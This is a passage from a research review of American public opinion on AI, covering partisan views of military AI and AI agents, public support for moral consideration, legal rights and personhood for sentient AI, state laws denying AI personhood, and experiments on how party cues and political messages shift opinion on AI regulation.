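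Opposition to letting AI make the final decision looks weaker when the question allows for exceptions. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group, asked 2,200 adults whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. 57% said no and 29% said yes, but 75% of the same sample agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Someone could want a human to approve air strikes but make an exception for a system that has two seconds to return fire.

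The widest gap in the table concerns a dispute between the government and an AI company. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic gave the military broader access to its AI models. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans told Morning Consult that punishing the company would be government overreach. Many respondents were probably reacting to who was in government and what it wanted the AI for, since Republicans are usually the party more opposed to government interference in business.

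### Government decisions and AI agents

The parties seem closer on AI in civilian government, though there is less evidence. In a 2025 survey of Californians, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unease about government use of AI across the political spectrum. Young people may be more open to such use than older people, but in a poll of young voters described by the Washington Times (2025), at least six in ten opposed handing policy, military or human rights decisions to an advanced AI.

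Even less is known about how party affects views of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) asked whether people worried more about autonomous agents harming humanity or humans using AI to do so. Of those polled, 33% chose agents and 52% chose humans, but the published summary does not compare the parties on this question. The closest evidence by party comes from the AI Policy Institute, which found that more than 80% of each party supported an off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch lets people stop an agent but doesn't require it to ask before acting, so someone could support one and still let an agent book flights or move money without approval.

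### Distrust of machines or of institutions

One explanation for these results is that ideology shapes how far people trust machines in general. If so, the same political side should be more willing to rely on AI whatever the task, and should remain so for years. Another is that people mainly judge the institution using the AI and its purpose, in which case the side that is more willing should vary with the institution and the task.

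The policing experiment gives some support to the idea of general trust. Strong Democrats were more supportive than strong Republicans of using AI both to detect misconduct (by 0.50 points) and to predict crime (by 0.29 points). The gap averaged about 0.40 points, and the purpose shifted it by only about 0.10 in either direction. Other research also finds that optimism about technology is the best predictor of support for AI. But *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, points out that this is close to saying that people who like technology like AI, and that it doesn't explain why some people are more optimistic than others.

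General trust cannot explain why conservatives in 2021 were warier than liberals of AI overall but more supportive of autonomous weapons. It also does not explain why Republicans trusted the same tool more when a sheriff used it than when the FBI did.

Differences in basic feelings about risk also don't easily explain how quickly the parties have changed places. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers University researchers they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, although confidence in the country as a whole had barely changed. Supporters of the two parties are unlikely to have swapped their feelings about risk in under two years, but a new president had taken office and embraced the AI industry, and the parties' views of AI companies had diverged as well, according to The Washington Times.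 If some conservatives in 2021 distrusted AI because they saw its makers as liberal, as Castelo and Ward thought possible, they would have had less reason to by 2026.

The reversal makes the military polls harder to interpret, because Republicans may be more comfortable with AI weapons partly because they have become more confident in AI generally. Asking the same people about weapons and about a use unconnected to the government, such as reading medical scans, would help separate confidence in AI from trust in the institution using it. A change of president would also help. If people are judging the institution, Democrats should become more comfortable with military AI, and Republicans less so, when a Democrat becomes president.

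## Who supports moral consideration and legal rights for AI?

Liberals are somewhat more willing than conservatives to give AI systems moral concern and legal protection, but most people on both sides probably oppose treating AI as a legal person. Conservatives are more likely to support bans on developing AI that could have feelings. Most of the evidence comes from American surveys between 2021 and 2024. Many of the questions were about "sentient AI", meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences such as pleasure and pain, so respondents were often judging a kind of AI that may not exist.

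### The moral circle and preference for hierarchy

In psychology, a person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person takes into account. For most people, family members are near the center, and strangers, animals and plants are further out. Across seven studies reported in 2019, the psychologist Adam Waytz and his colleagues found that liberals showed more concern than conservatives for friends relative to family, for the world relative to the nation, and for nonhumans relative to humans. If that tendency extends to machines, liberals should care more than conservatives about how people treat AI.

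Attitudes to hierarchy lead to a similar prediction. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others. Researchers measure it by asking how strongly people agree, for example, that having some groups on top benefits everybody. People who score high tend to be more conservative, more hostile to immigrants and more inclined to put humans above animals, so they would presumably put humans above AI too.

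These predictions may be wrong. Refugees and farm animals have little power, whereas some of the world's richest companies own the leading AI systems. A liberal who dislikes corporate power might therefore think that giving an AI system rights would mainly benefit its owner.

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) tested the prediction about hierarchy in an online survey of 283 Americans. One of its measures was moral exclusion, or how far people rejected ideas such as applying considerations of fairness to artificial beings. Among people with the same politics, age and other characteristics, each extra point on the seven-point scale of social dominance orientation went with only 0.03 more points of moral exclusion, which is indistinguishable from zero.

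Conservatism predicted moral exclusion better, at 0.16 points for each step on another seven-point scale, or about one point between someone very liberal and someone very conservative (6 × 0.16). However, the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The sample was poorly suited to testing the theory, because participants leaned liberal and averaged only 2.26 out of 7 on social dominance orientation. It included few people who strongly favor hierarchy, so it provides little evidence about what such people think of AI.

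Identifying as a science fiction fan predicted moral exclusion more strongly than politics did. Moral exclusion was more than two points lower (6 × 0.38) among people who embraced that identity most strongly than among those who rejected it most strongly. People who thought artificial beings could contain a spirit were also less inclined to exclude AI. The strongest predictor was prejudice against beings not made of biological material, but it explains little because the researchers measured it partly by asking whether artificial beings always count for less than humans, which is very close to moral exclusion itself.

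### Legal protection, personhood and the right to sue

People can care about a being and still disagree about what legal status it should have. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about general protection and two specific kinds of legal status. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded eight who failed a simple multiplication problem.

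Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects the welfare of nine groups and how much it should. One was sentient AI, "assuming its existence". Participants then said which groups include at least some "persons" and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases, a right called standing. The table shows six of the nine groups, ordered by how much protection participants wanted for them.

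| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Nonhuman animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People in the far future | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

People wanted the law to protect sentient AI about twice as much as they thought it does now. But fewer people supported legal personhood or standing for sentient AI than for any other group, including corporations, even though they wanted the law to protect corporations slightly less than sentient AI.

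The answers about personhood are hard to interpret because many participants do not seem to have used the legal meaning of "person". American law treats corporations as persons, but only 54% of participants counted any corporations as persons, the same share as for the environment. In an earlier survey of American law professors, only about 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as legal persons. Martínez and Winter suspect that lawyers and the public understand the word differently. If so, some of the 33.4% may have meant that a being with feelings would be like a person, not that it should be able to own property or sign contracts.

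Liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. The paper does not give a usable figure for its size, because the number in that place appears to be the model's baseline. Liberals were also more likely to endorse personhood, with a coefficient of 0.098 for each of the six steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. For yes-or-no answers, Martínez and Winter used logistic regression, in which coefficients add to the logarithm of the odds. Over all six steps, the odds of endorsing personhood therefore rise by a factor of about 1.8:

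e^(6 × 0.098) = e^0.588 ≈ 1.8

If a centrist has a one-in-three chance of endorsing personhood, a strong conservative would have about a 27% chance and a strong liberal about 40%. That is a real difference, but most strong liberals would still not endorse personhood.

Ideology did not significantly predict support for standing (p = 0.226). Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion influences people's views on personhood and general protection more than their views on who can sue. This is plausible, since standing sounds like a procedural technicality, but ideology's effects on standing and personhood may not differ. If the researchers estimated both effects about equally precisely, the coefficient for standing would be about 0.04. If it also pointed in the liberal direction, the gap between it and the personhood coefficient of 0.098 could easily be due to chance.

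### Public support for AI rights since 2021

The longest-running evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization. The institute surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021, a new sample of 1,169 in spring 2023 and another of 1,099 in late 2024. A separate group of 1,099 people answered a one-time supplement with different questions in mid-2023. The researchers recruited participants from online panels and matched each sample to the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income.

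*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported that 38% of respondents in 2023 agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", almost the same as in 2021 (37%). Respondents had first read a definition of sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In the 2023 supplement, 69% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI.

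These percentages exclude people who answered "no opinion", so they overstate support among the whole public. In 2021, an average of 18% of respondents had no opinion on the questions about protecting sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). If the question on legal rights was typical, only about 30% of all respondents supported legal rights that year (0.37 × 0.82). An average of 15% had no opinion on the ban and two related proposals, so about 49% of all respondents supported a ban (0.577 × 0.85), not 58%.

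Support for moral consideration and legal rights for AI depends on what the question proposes and whether it describes the AI as sentient. The supplement repeated several statements from the main 2023 survey without the word "sentient", and the table compares the answers.

| Statement | Sentient AIs | All AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 76% | 61% |
| They deserve respect | 71% | 56% |
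| Supports welfare standards for them | 58% | 43% |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 45% | 30% |
| They belong in the moral circle | 45% | 36% |
| Supports legal rights for them | 38% | 27% |

The two columns come from different samples, and the supplement's greater emphasis on AI's risks to humans may also have lowered sympathy. The order of the statements is still informative, with most people objecting to cruelty and a minority supporting legal rights. Similarly, an earlier study by Lima and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues summarize, found that people rejected most of 11 possible rights for AI, such as freedom of speech, but favored protecting it from cruel treatment.

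People who include animals and the environment in their moral circle often leave out sentient AI. In the main 2023 survey, 91% of those with an opinion said that animals belong in the moral circle and 87% said the environment does, about twice the share who said so of sentient AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found statistically significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in between. People felt more threatened by AI and were more likely to think it could reason, but their support for protecting sentient AI did not change significantly.

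Support for banning sentient AI rose across the three main waves, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The first increase could have been due to chance, but the total rise of 8 points is too large for that. The supplement's figure of 69% was higher than those before and after it, possibly because many of the supplement's other questions were about AI's dangers.

For the 2024 wave, the researchers also put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the Prolific sample was more liberal and less religious than the main sample but showed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 on a five-point scale compared with 2.94. It was also less supportive of banning sentient AI, with 57% in favor.

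Politics explained less than 2% of that gap in moral concern, and all the characteristics the researchers examined together explained only about 4%. Prolific users may differ from other Americans in ways the survey did not measure, such as how carefully they read the questions. Martínez and Winter also used Prolific, so their figure of one-third for personhood could be too low for the country as a whole, though their comparison between liberals and conservatives may still hold.

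### The effects of political orientation and religion

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, estimated how well various characteristics predicted attitudes in the AIMS surveys. The table shows the results for political orientation. Each figure is the change in an attitude, in standard deviations, when conservatism rises by one standard deviation and other characteristics stay the same.

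| Attitude | Effect of conservatism |
|---|---|
| Support for bans on technologies such as sentient AI | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI may harm people | +0.14 |
| Belief that AI threatens humanity's existence | +0.11 |
| Belief that AI should be subservient to humans | +0.11 |
| Concern about the suffering of language models | −0.10 |
| Moral concern for AI in general | −0.11 |
| Moral concern for sentient AI | −0.12 |

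The directions of these effects fit the moral-circle research, but the effects are small. The largest is for bans, where people who call themselves very liberal and people who call themselves very conservative differ by about one point on a seven-point scale. Conservatives were a little less concerned about AI's welfare, but the effect of conservatism on support for policies to protect AI was below 0.1, too small for the researchers to list.

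The strongest predictor overall was how often people read or watched material about AI, including fiction. Its effect on support for protecting AI was 0.25, more than twice the largest effect politics could have had. Stories about AI may make people more sympathetic to it, or people who already find robots appealing may seek out more of these stories.

Conservatives' support for bans is more surprising, because they were less willing than liberals to have the government regulate AI when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2021. In the AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023, conservatives were more willing than liberals to have governments ban a whole class of AI. One explanation is that the index of support for bans also covered AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which some conservatives may see as violations of the natural order. Banning something that does not exist yet also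 costs existing businesses little, so people who generally dislike regulation may not object to it.

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life, but by 2025 Pew found the two parties equally worried. If conservatives supported bans mainly because they felt threatened by AI, their lead on this question could have shrunk since they were asked.

Political views also predict what people expect of a future with sentient AI. For *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) asked 2,401 people in the 2021 and 2023 waves to imagine that sentient AI is widespread and to rate six predictions from 1 to 5, including how cruelly people would treat AI and how necessary it would be to campaign for AI rights. More liberal people gave higher ratings to all six. For each step toward the conservative end of a five-point political scale,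 ratings of the need for campaigning were 0.12 points lower, or about half a point from one end to the other, and ratings of cruelty were 0.08 points lower.

Religion had a less consistent effect. People with no religion rated future cruelty 0.20 points higher than religious people, and exploitation of AI's labor 0.14 points higher. They were also more likely to think that campaigning for AI rights would be necessary. But religion made no significant difference to whether people thought that AI welfare would be an important social issue or that it would be important to make fewer sentient AIs unhappy.

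These are predictions, so they do not directly show what people want. A churchgoer who expects little cruelty toward AI may object to cruelty as much as an atheist does but have more faith in human kindness. That could help reconcile this result with the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people who were more religious worried slightly more that AI systems could suffer.

Pauketat and colleagues' analysis may also hide some of religion's influence. They compared religious and non-religious people who were equally likely to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit, a belief that strongly predicted concern for AI's future. If religion makes some people more open to this belief, the comparison would leave out that effect. For others, the belief that only humans have souls could have the opposite effect, and a yes-or-no measure of religion combines the two groups.

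*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found that political orientation and being religious were among the most consistent predictors of attitudes in the 2023 supplement, along with age, gender and exposure to AI. Each predicted at least five of the eight attitudes examined, which ranged from trust in AI to concern about its treatment. But religion was not among the four strongest predictors that Anthis and colleagues identified across the AIMS surveys.

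### Supporting both rights and a ban

In the main 2023 survey, 37.7% of Americans with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI and 61.5% supported banning it. These figures add up to slightly less than 100%, so they don't show that anyone supported both. Support for a ban was 69% in a different 2023 sample, so adding that figure to the 38% who supported legal rights doesn't show an overlap either.

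Many people probably supported a ban on sentient AI while also feeling moral concern for it. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between general caution about developing sentient AI and moral concern for it. If support for a ban and support for legal rights were also unrelated in 2023, about 23% of people would have supported both (0.377 × 0.615). The overlap between support for a ban and milder forms of concern must be larger. Since 71% thought sentient AIs deserve respect and 61.5% supported a ban, at least 32% must have held both views (71 + 61.5 − 100), assuming the same people had opinions on both.

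Someone can consistently oppose creating sentient AI and still want protection for any that exists. Concern for AI can also be a reason to support a ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could create artificial suffering, and his proposal partly inspired the survey's questions about bans.

But concern for AI does not seem to be the main reason people support bans. In the data from 2021 and 2023, support for bans had a correlation of 0.47 with the belief that AI may harm people, which accounts for about 22% of the variance. It had no correlation with expecting people to treat sentient AI cruelly. If most supporters wanted to prevent AI from suffering, people who expected more cruelty should have supported bans more strongly. Fear for humans fits the data better. Someone who supports a ban out of fear can still think that torturing a sentient being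 is wrong.

Some people may also agree with nearly any statement in a survey. In the main 2023 survey, 54% agreed that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want, and 71% said that sentient AIs deserve respect, so at least 25% agreed with both. A few of them may have been thinking of non-sentient AI when they agreed with the first statement, but others probably had no settled view.

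In the more recent 2023 supplement, people who saw AI as more dangerous tended to be less concerned about how humans treat it and less supportive of a bill of rights for sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues worry that publicity about AI's risks could make people care less about AI's welfare, but their data cannot establish this. A simpler explanation is that people who like AI trust it more, fear it less and feel more sympathy for it, which could produce the same pattern even if publicity about risks had no effect on these attitudes.

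Campaigners for AI welfare might find different allies from campaigners for AI safety. A ban on sentient AI could appeal both to conservatives who fear it and to liberals who think it might suffer, but most of those conservatives would not support a law giving sentient AI rights.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some Republican-led states have already barred AI from legal personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law, sponsored by the Republican Walt Brooks, forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, as well as for bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects.

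Both laws were probably aimed mainly at the movement to win legal rights for nature, and their lists include AI as an addition. Campaigners in several countries have sought legal personhood for rivers and lakes so that people can go to court on nature's behalf, and some Utahns wanted rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

This makes the two laws poor evidence of a party divide over AI. A Democrat could have voted against the Utah bill to protect the lake. In Martínez and Winter's survey, 54% said that the environment includes at least some persons, compared with 33.4% for sentient AI, so the ban on personhood for nature is probably more controversial than the ban for AI. The passage of these laws does not show a wider consensus either, because Republicans had large enough majorities in both states to pass them alone.

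In 2025, Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative in Ohio, introduced House Bill 469, which deals only with AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also prevent them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors, and would make humans responsible for any harm AI causes. Claggett has said he wants to keep AI from acting as a human in law, for example by holding a spouse's power to make financial or medical decisions.

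Many liberals could support most of this for reasons of their own. If an AI system could own property and be liable for its own debts, a company might blame the system for an accident and leave the victims to sue a defendant with no money. People who want to hold technology companies accountable therefore have a reason to oppose personhood for their products. The survey evidence also suggests that liberals would not be hard to persuade of the policy, since probably only about 40% of even strong liberals would endorse personhood for sentient AI.

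Denying AI legal personhood leaves room to protect it. Animals are not legal persons in Idaho or Utah, but both states punish cruelty to them. A legislature could treat AI the same way if evidence emerged that it suffers, and 76% of Americans with an opinion already think torturing a sentient AI would be wrong. But a law declaring that no AI system is sentient would make such protection harder to justify, even if that evidence emerged. If the parties come to disagree about the status of AI, they are more likely to disagree about protecting it from suffering than about letting it own property, because liberals and conservatives differ in how much concern they feel about its suffering.

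## Do messages from parties and leaders change opinions about AI?

Messages from politicians can change what people want done about AI, but in an experiment with 11,418 people the effects were mostly small and had disappeared about two months later. On other issues, a leader's backing can move a party's supporters toward policies the party usually opposes. Whether this would happen with AI depends partly on whether the parties take clear, opposing positions.

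### How party cues work

A party cue can change someone's opinion in two ways. A voter who has never thought about licensing AI developers may use her party's position as a shortcut, assuming that its politicians share her values and have looked into the question. Or she may adopt the position out of loyalty to her party. Learning what the policy would do should make her rely less on the cue if she uses it as a shortcut, but should make little difference if she is following it out of loyalty.

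*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This partly supports the idea that people use party cues as a shortcut, since thinking harder helps little when a party label is the only information someone has.

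Cues from parties and leaders should have the most influence on unfamiliar issues and among people who know little about them, so they may strongly affect opinions about AI. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues asked Americans, Germans and Italians how systems such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers. Only 24% chose the correct one, prediction techniques, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

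Party cues divide people only if the parties disagree. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock, 2025) reanalyzed experiments and found that learning a party supported a policy made the party's supporters more favorable to it and the party's opponents less so. Suppose a leader's endorsement raises support by 8 points in the leader's own party and lowers it by 4 in the other. If one leader endorses an AI law, the gap between the parties shifts by 12 points. If both endorse it and the effects add together, support rises by 4 points in each party (8 − 4) and the gap stays the same.

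### Policies attributed to Trump

Donald Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, which allowed the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope to separate loyalty to a leader from ideology. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), they told some people that Trump had taken the liberal position on a policy and others that he had taken the conservative one. Republicans, especially those who knew little about politics, tended to move toward whichever position they were told Trump had taken. They also found some evidence that Democrats followed Barack Obama.

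Barber and Pope (2023) then asked, in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, whether people resist such cues on issues they care about. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, 978 people rated the importance of 20 issues. After the elections, the same people gave their views on a policy in each area. Each question mentioned, at random, a liberal position taken by Trump, a conservative one or neither. The researchers scored support for the liberal side of each question as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0.

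A liberal cue from Trump moved Republicans' answers 0.32 points in the liberal direction on issues they did not care about at all, and 0.22 points on issues they cared about very much. Switching from opposition to support counts as 2 points, so a 0.22-point shift is equivalent to 11% of Republicans changing sides. Conservative cues had more effect on the issues Republicans cared about most, where they moved answers 0.18 points in the conservative direction. On the issues Republicans cared about least, the shift was only 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

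Caring about an issue thus seems to make Republicans less likely to follow Trump away from their party's usual position and more likely to follow him toward it. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the margins of error overlap and people called an issue "not at all" important in only 3% of cases. Barber and Pope also could not separate Trump's personal influence from that of the Republican label.

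More than half of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little about AI. Republicans may therefore not see regulating AI as a liberal policy, and those who care about AI may have no party position to defend. If Republicans do see it as a liberal policy, a Republican president who favored it could still persuade many of them, though he would have the least success with those who care most about AI.

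### Division without leaders

The cultural theory of risk implies that people could divide over AI without hearing from any politician, with individualists less worried than people with more communal or egalitarian values. Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this idea on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. At the time, nanotechnology was as unfamiliar to most people as AI regulation is now.

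*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 Americans, more than 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a neutral description. The others also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and a paragraph on its possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks are much greater) to 4 (the benefits are much greater). The table shows the averages for the main groups, which overlap.

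| Worldview | Description only | Description, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| All individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| All communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average hardly changed, because individualists and communitarians who read the same balanced paragraphs ended up further apart. Polls had shown that people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it, and some researchers expected the rest of the public to like it too as they learned more. This result counted against that prediction. The people who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about mad cow disease, nuclear power and guns, which suggests that they were relaxed about risk before they learned about it.

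The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), called this strong evidence that cultural values shape attitudes, but the movements were small. After reading the paragraphs, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were only 0.24 points apart on the four-point scale. The statistical tests looked only for movement in the predicted direction, which makes such movement easier to detect. The split between hierarchs and egalitarians met only a looser statistical standard than the split between individualists and communitarians did.

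Another experiment suggests that people's response to an argument depends on both their own values and those of the person making it. In the summer of 2007, Braman, Kahan and colleagues presented arguments about nanotechnology to about 1,600 adults (*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, 2008). In one part of the study, readers could recognize the cultural values of the advocates making the arguments. When each advocate took the side that readers with the same values already leaned toward, readers divided more sharply. When the advocates swapped sides, readers followed the advocate who shared their values and divided in the opposite direction. When the advocates' values had no consistent link with their positions, the division disappeared.

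Party leaders could have a similar influence on opinions about AI, since people can use a politician's party to judge quickly whether he shares their values. An individualist who hears someone he trusts warn about AI might become more worried than an egalitarian who hears the same warning. This could happen even if individualists are more favorable to AI when nobody they trust has taken a side.

It is also unclear how people would divide over AI based on their values alone, since egalitarians were unexpectedly favorable to it in the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered an experiment in which people reflect on either their economic or their cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy. With a planned sample of 600 to 800, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between identity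 groups' reactions only if that difference were about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily miss effects as small as most of those in the experiments described here.

### Experiments with messages about AI

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of a message from the effect of its source. The experiment, whose plan was registered in advance, was part of a representative survey of Americans. Participants saw media messages about racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs or the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers randomly varied what the messages said and who delivered them, then measured support for policies to regulate AI. If the effect of a warning about job losses depends on who gives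 it, people are responding at least partly to the source. The abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council describes this design but does not report the effects.

Battiston and colleagues focused on the argument a politician makes. In October and November 2024, they randomly assigned people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

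Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave reasons, and said whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
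|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement changed people's reasons more than their conclusions, perhaps because 64% of those who read no statement already wanted intervention. The effects on particular policies were less consistent. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, though the evidence was borderline. Some people who read the optimistic statement may have rejected "intervention" in general but liked particular measures when they saw them listed.

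The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Optimists responded most to warnings about jobs, and pessimists responded most to the promise of new ones. The effects did not differ significantly between left and right. The opposite happened in an experiment on nanotechnology, where reading about both benefits and risks made people with different values disagree more. The two results are only loosely comparable, because one experiment measured opinions about risks and the other measured opinions about government action.

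Battiston and colleagues concluded that political messages about AI reduce polarization, which they measured by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one, rather than by the distance between parties. They used a fictitious politician so that nobody would mistake the statement for a real leader's speech. A Republican who finds an argument about job losses persuasive when it comes from a fictitious politician might reject it from a prominent Democrat.

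Expressing an opinion in a survey also takes little effort. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

Real-world warnings about AI do not seem to have had much effect either. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement signed by leading AI researchers and executives that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that this statement and similar warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and argued that campaigners should not try to engage the public directly on existential risk. This evidence does not come from an experiment, so it cannot show how much interest there would have been without the warnings.

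Parties might also affect opinions about AI through how they use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, to test whether people discount such stories about their own party. One outcome was support for an immediate pause in the development and use of powerful AI systems. In a group of 1,477 people who strongly preferred Republicans to Democrats, about 41% supported this. But these stories are not party cues in the usual sense, because they do not include the party's position on what the law should be.

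### Calling a chatbot politically biased

Politicians can also accuse AI systems of bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

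Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and a quarter read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data might tilt it toward the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same warning along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had donated to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

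Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28% less:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.28

The share who completely abandoned their belief fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so the effect came from telling people that the chatbot favored the other side. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe this already, but the warning's effect did not differ significantly between the parties. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, which suggests that they were resisting it rather than ignoring it.

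The strongest warning lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not ask whether the government should regulate or slow AI, and we cannot infer the answer from distrust. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT is biased toward liberals might want a law requiring it to be neutral, while another might oppose such a law because she expects the regulators to be liberals. Accusations of bias could therefore make both parties trust AI less without changing how far apart they are on regulation.

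### Lasting effects

The effect of a single message on support for intervention on AI faded within about two months. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, those who had read different statements no longer gave different answers about intervention or any specific policy. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 750 people. With groups that large, the survey would very likely have detected the original 9-point difference between readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements, but it could have missed a difference of two or three points.

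This fits a prediction in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) that messages which only bring certain considerations to mind will have fleeting effects, while the effects of new information will last longer. Most people have already heard that AI might take jobs, so a speech about it may only remind them of the danger. News that their party had promised to ban superintelligence would be new information, so its effect might last longer.

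Even then, the effect might be smaller outside an experiment. Skytte's *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues* used 70 real news articles about political proposals, in versions with and without the parties' positions. Among 12,177 Americans, this information had mostly modest effects on opinion. *Do voters follow?* tracked Norwegians' views over four rounds of interviews before, during and after a 2014 government proposal to ban street begging. Party cues again had modest effects, and when one party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow. Persuasion by AI may also be weaker in everyday life than in a single conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) bases its conclusion on a field experiment.

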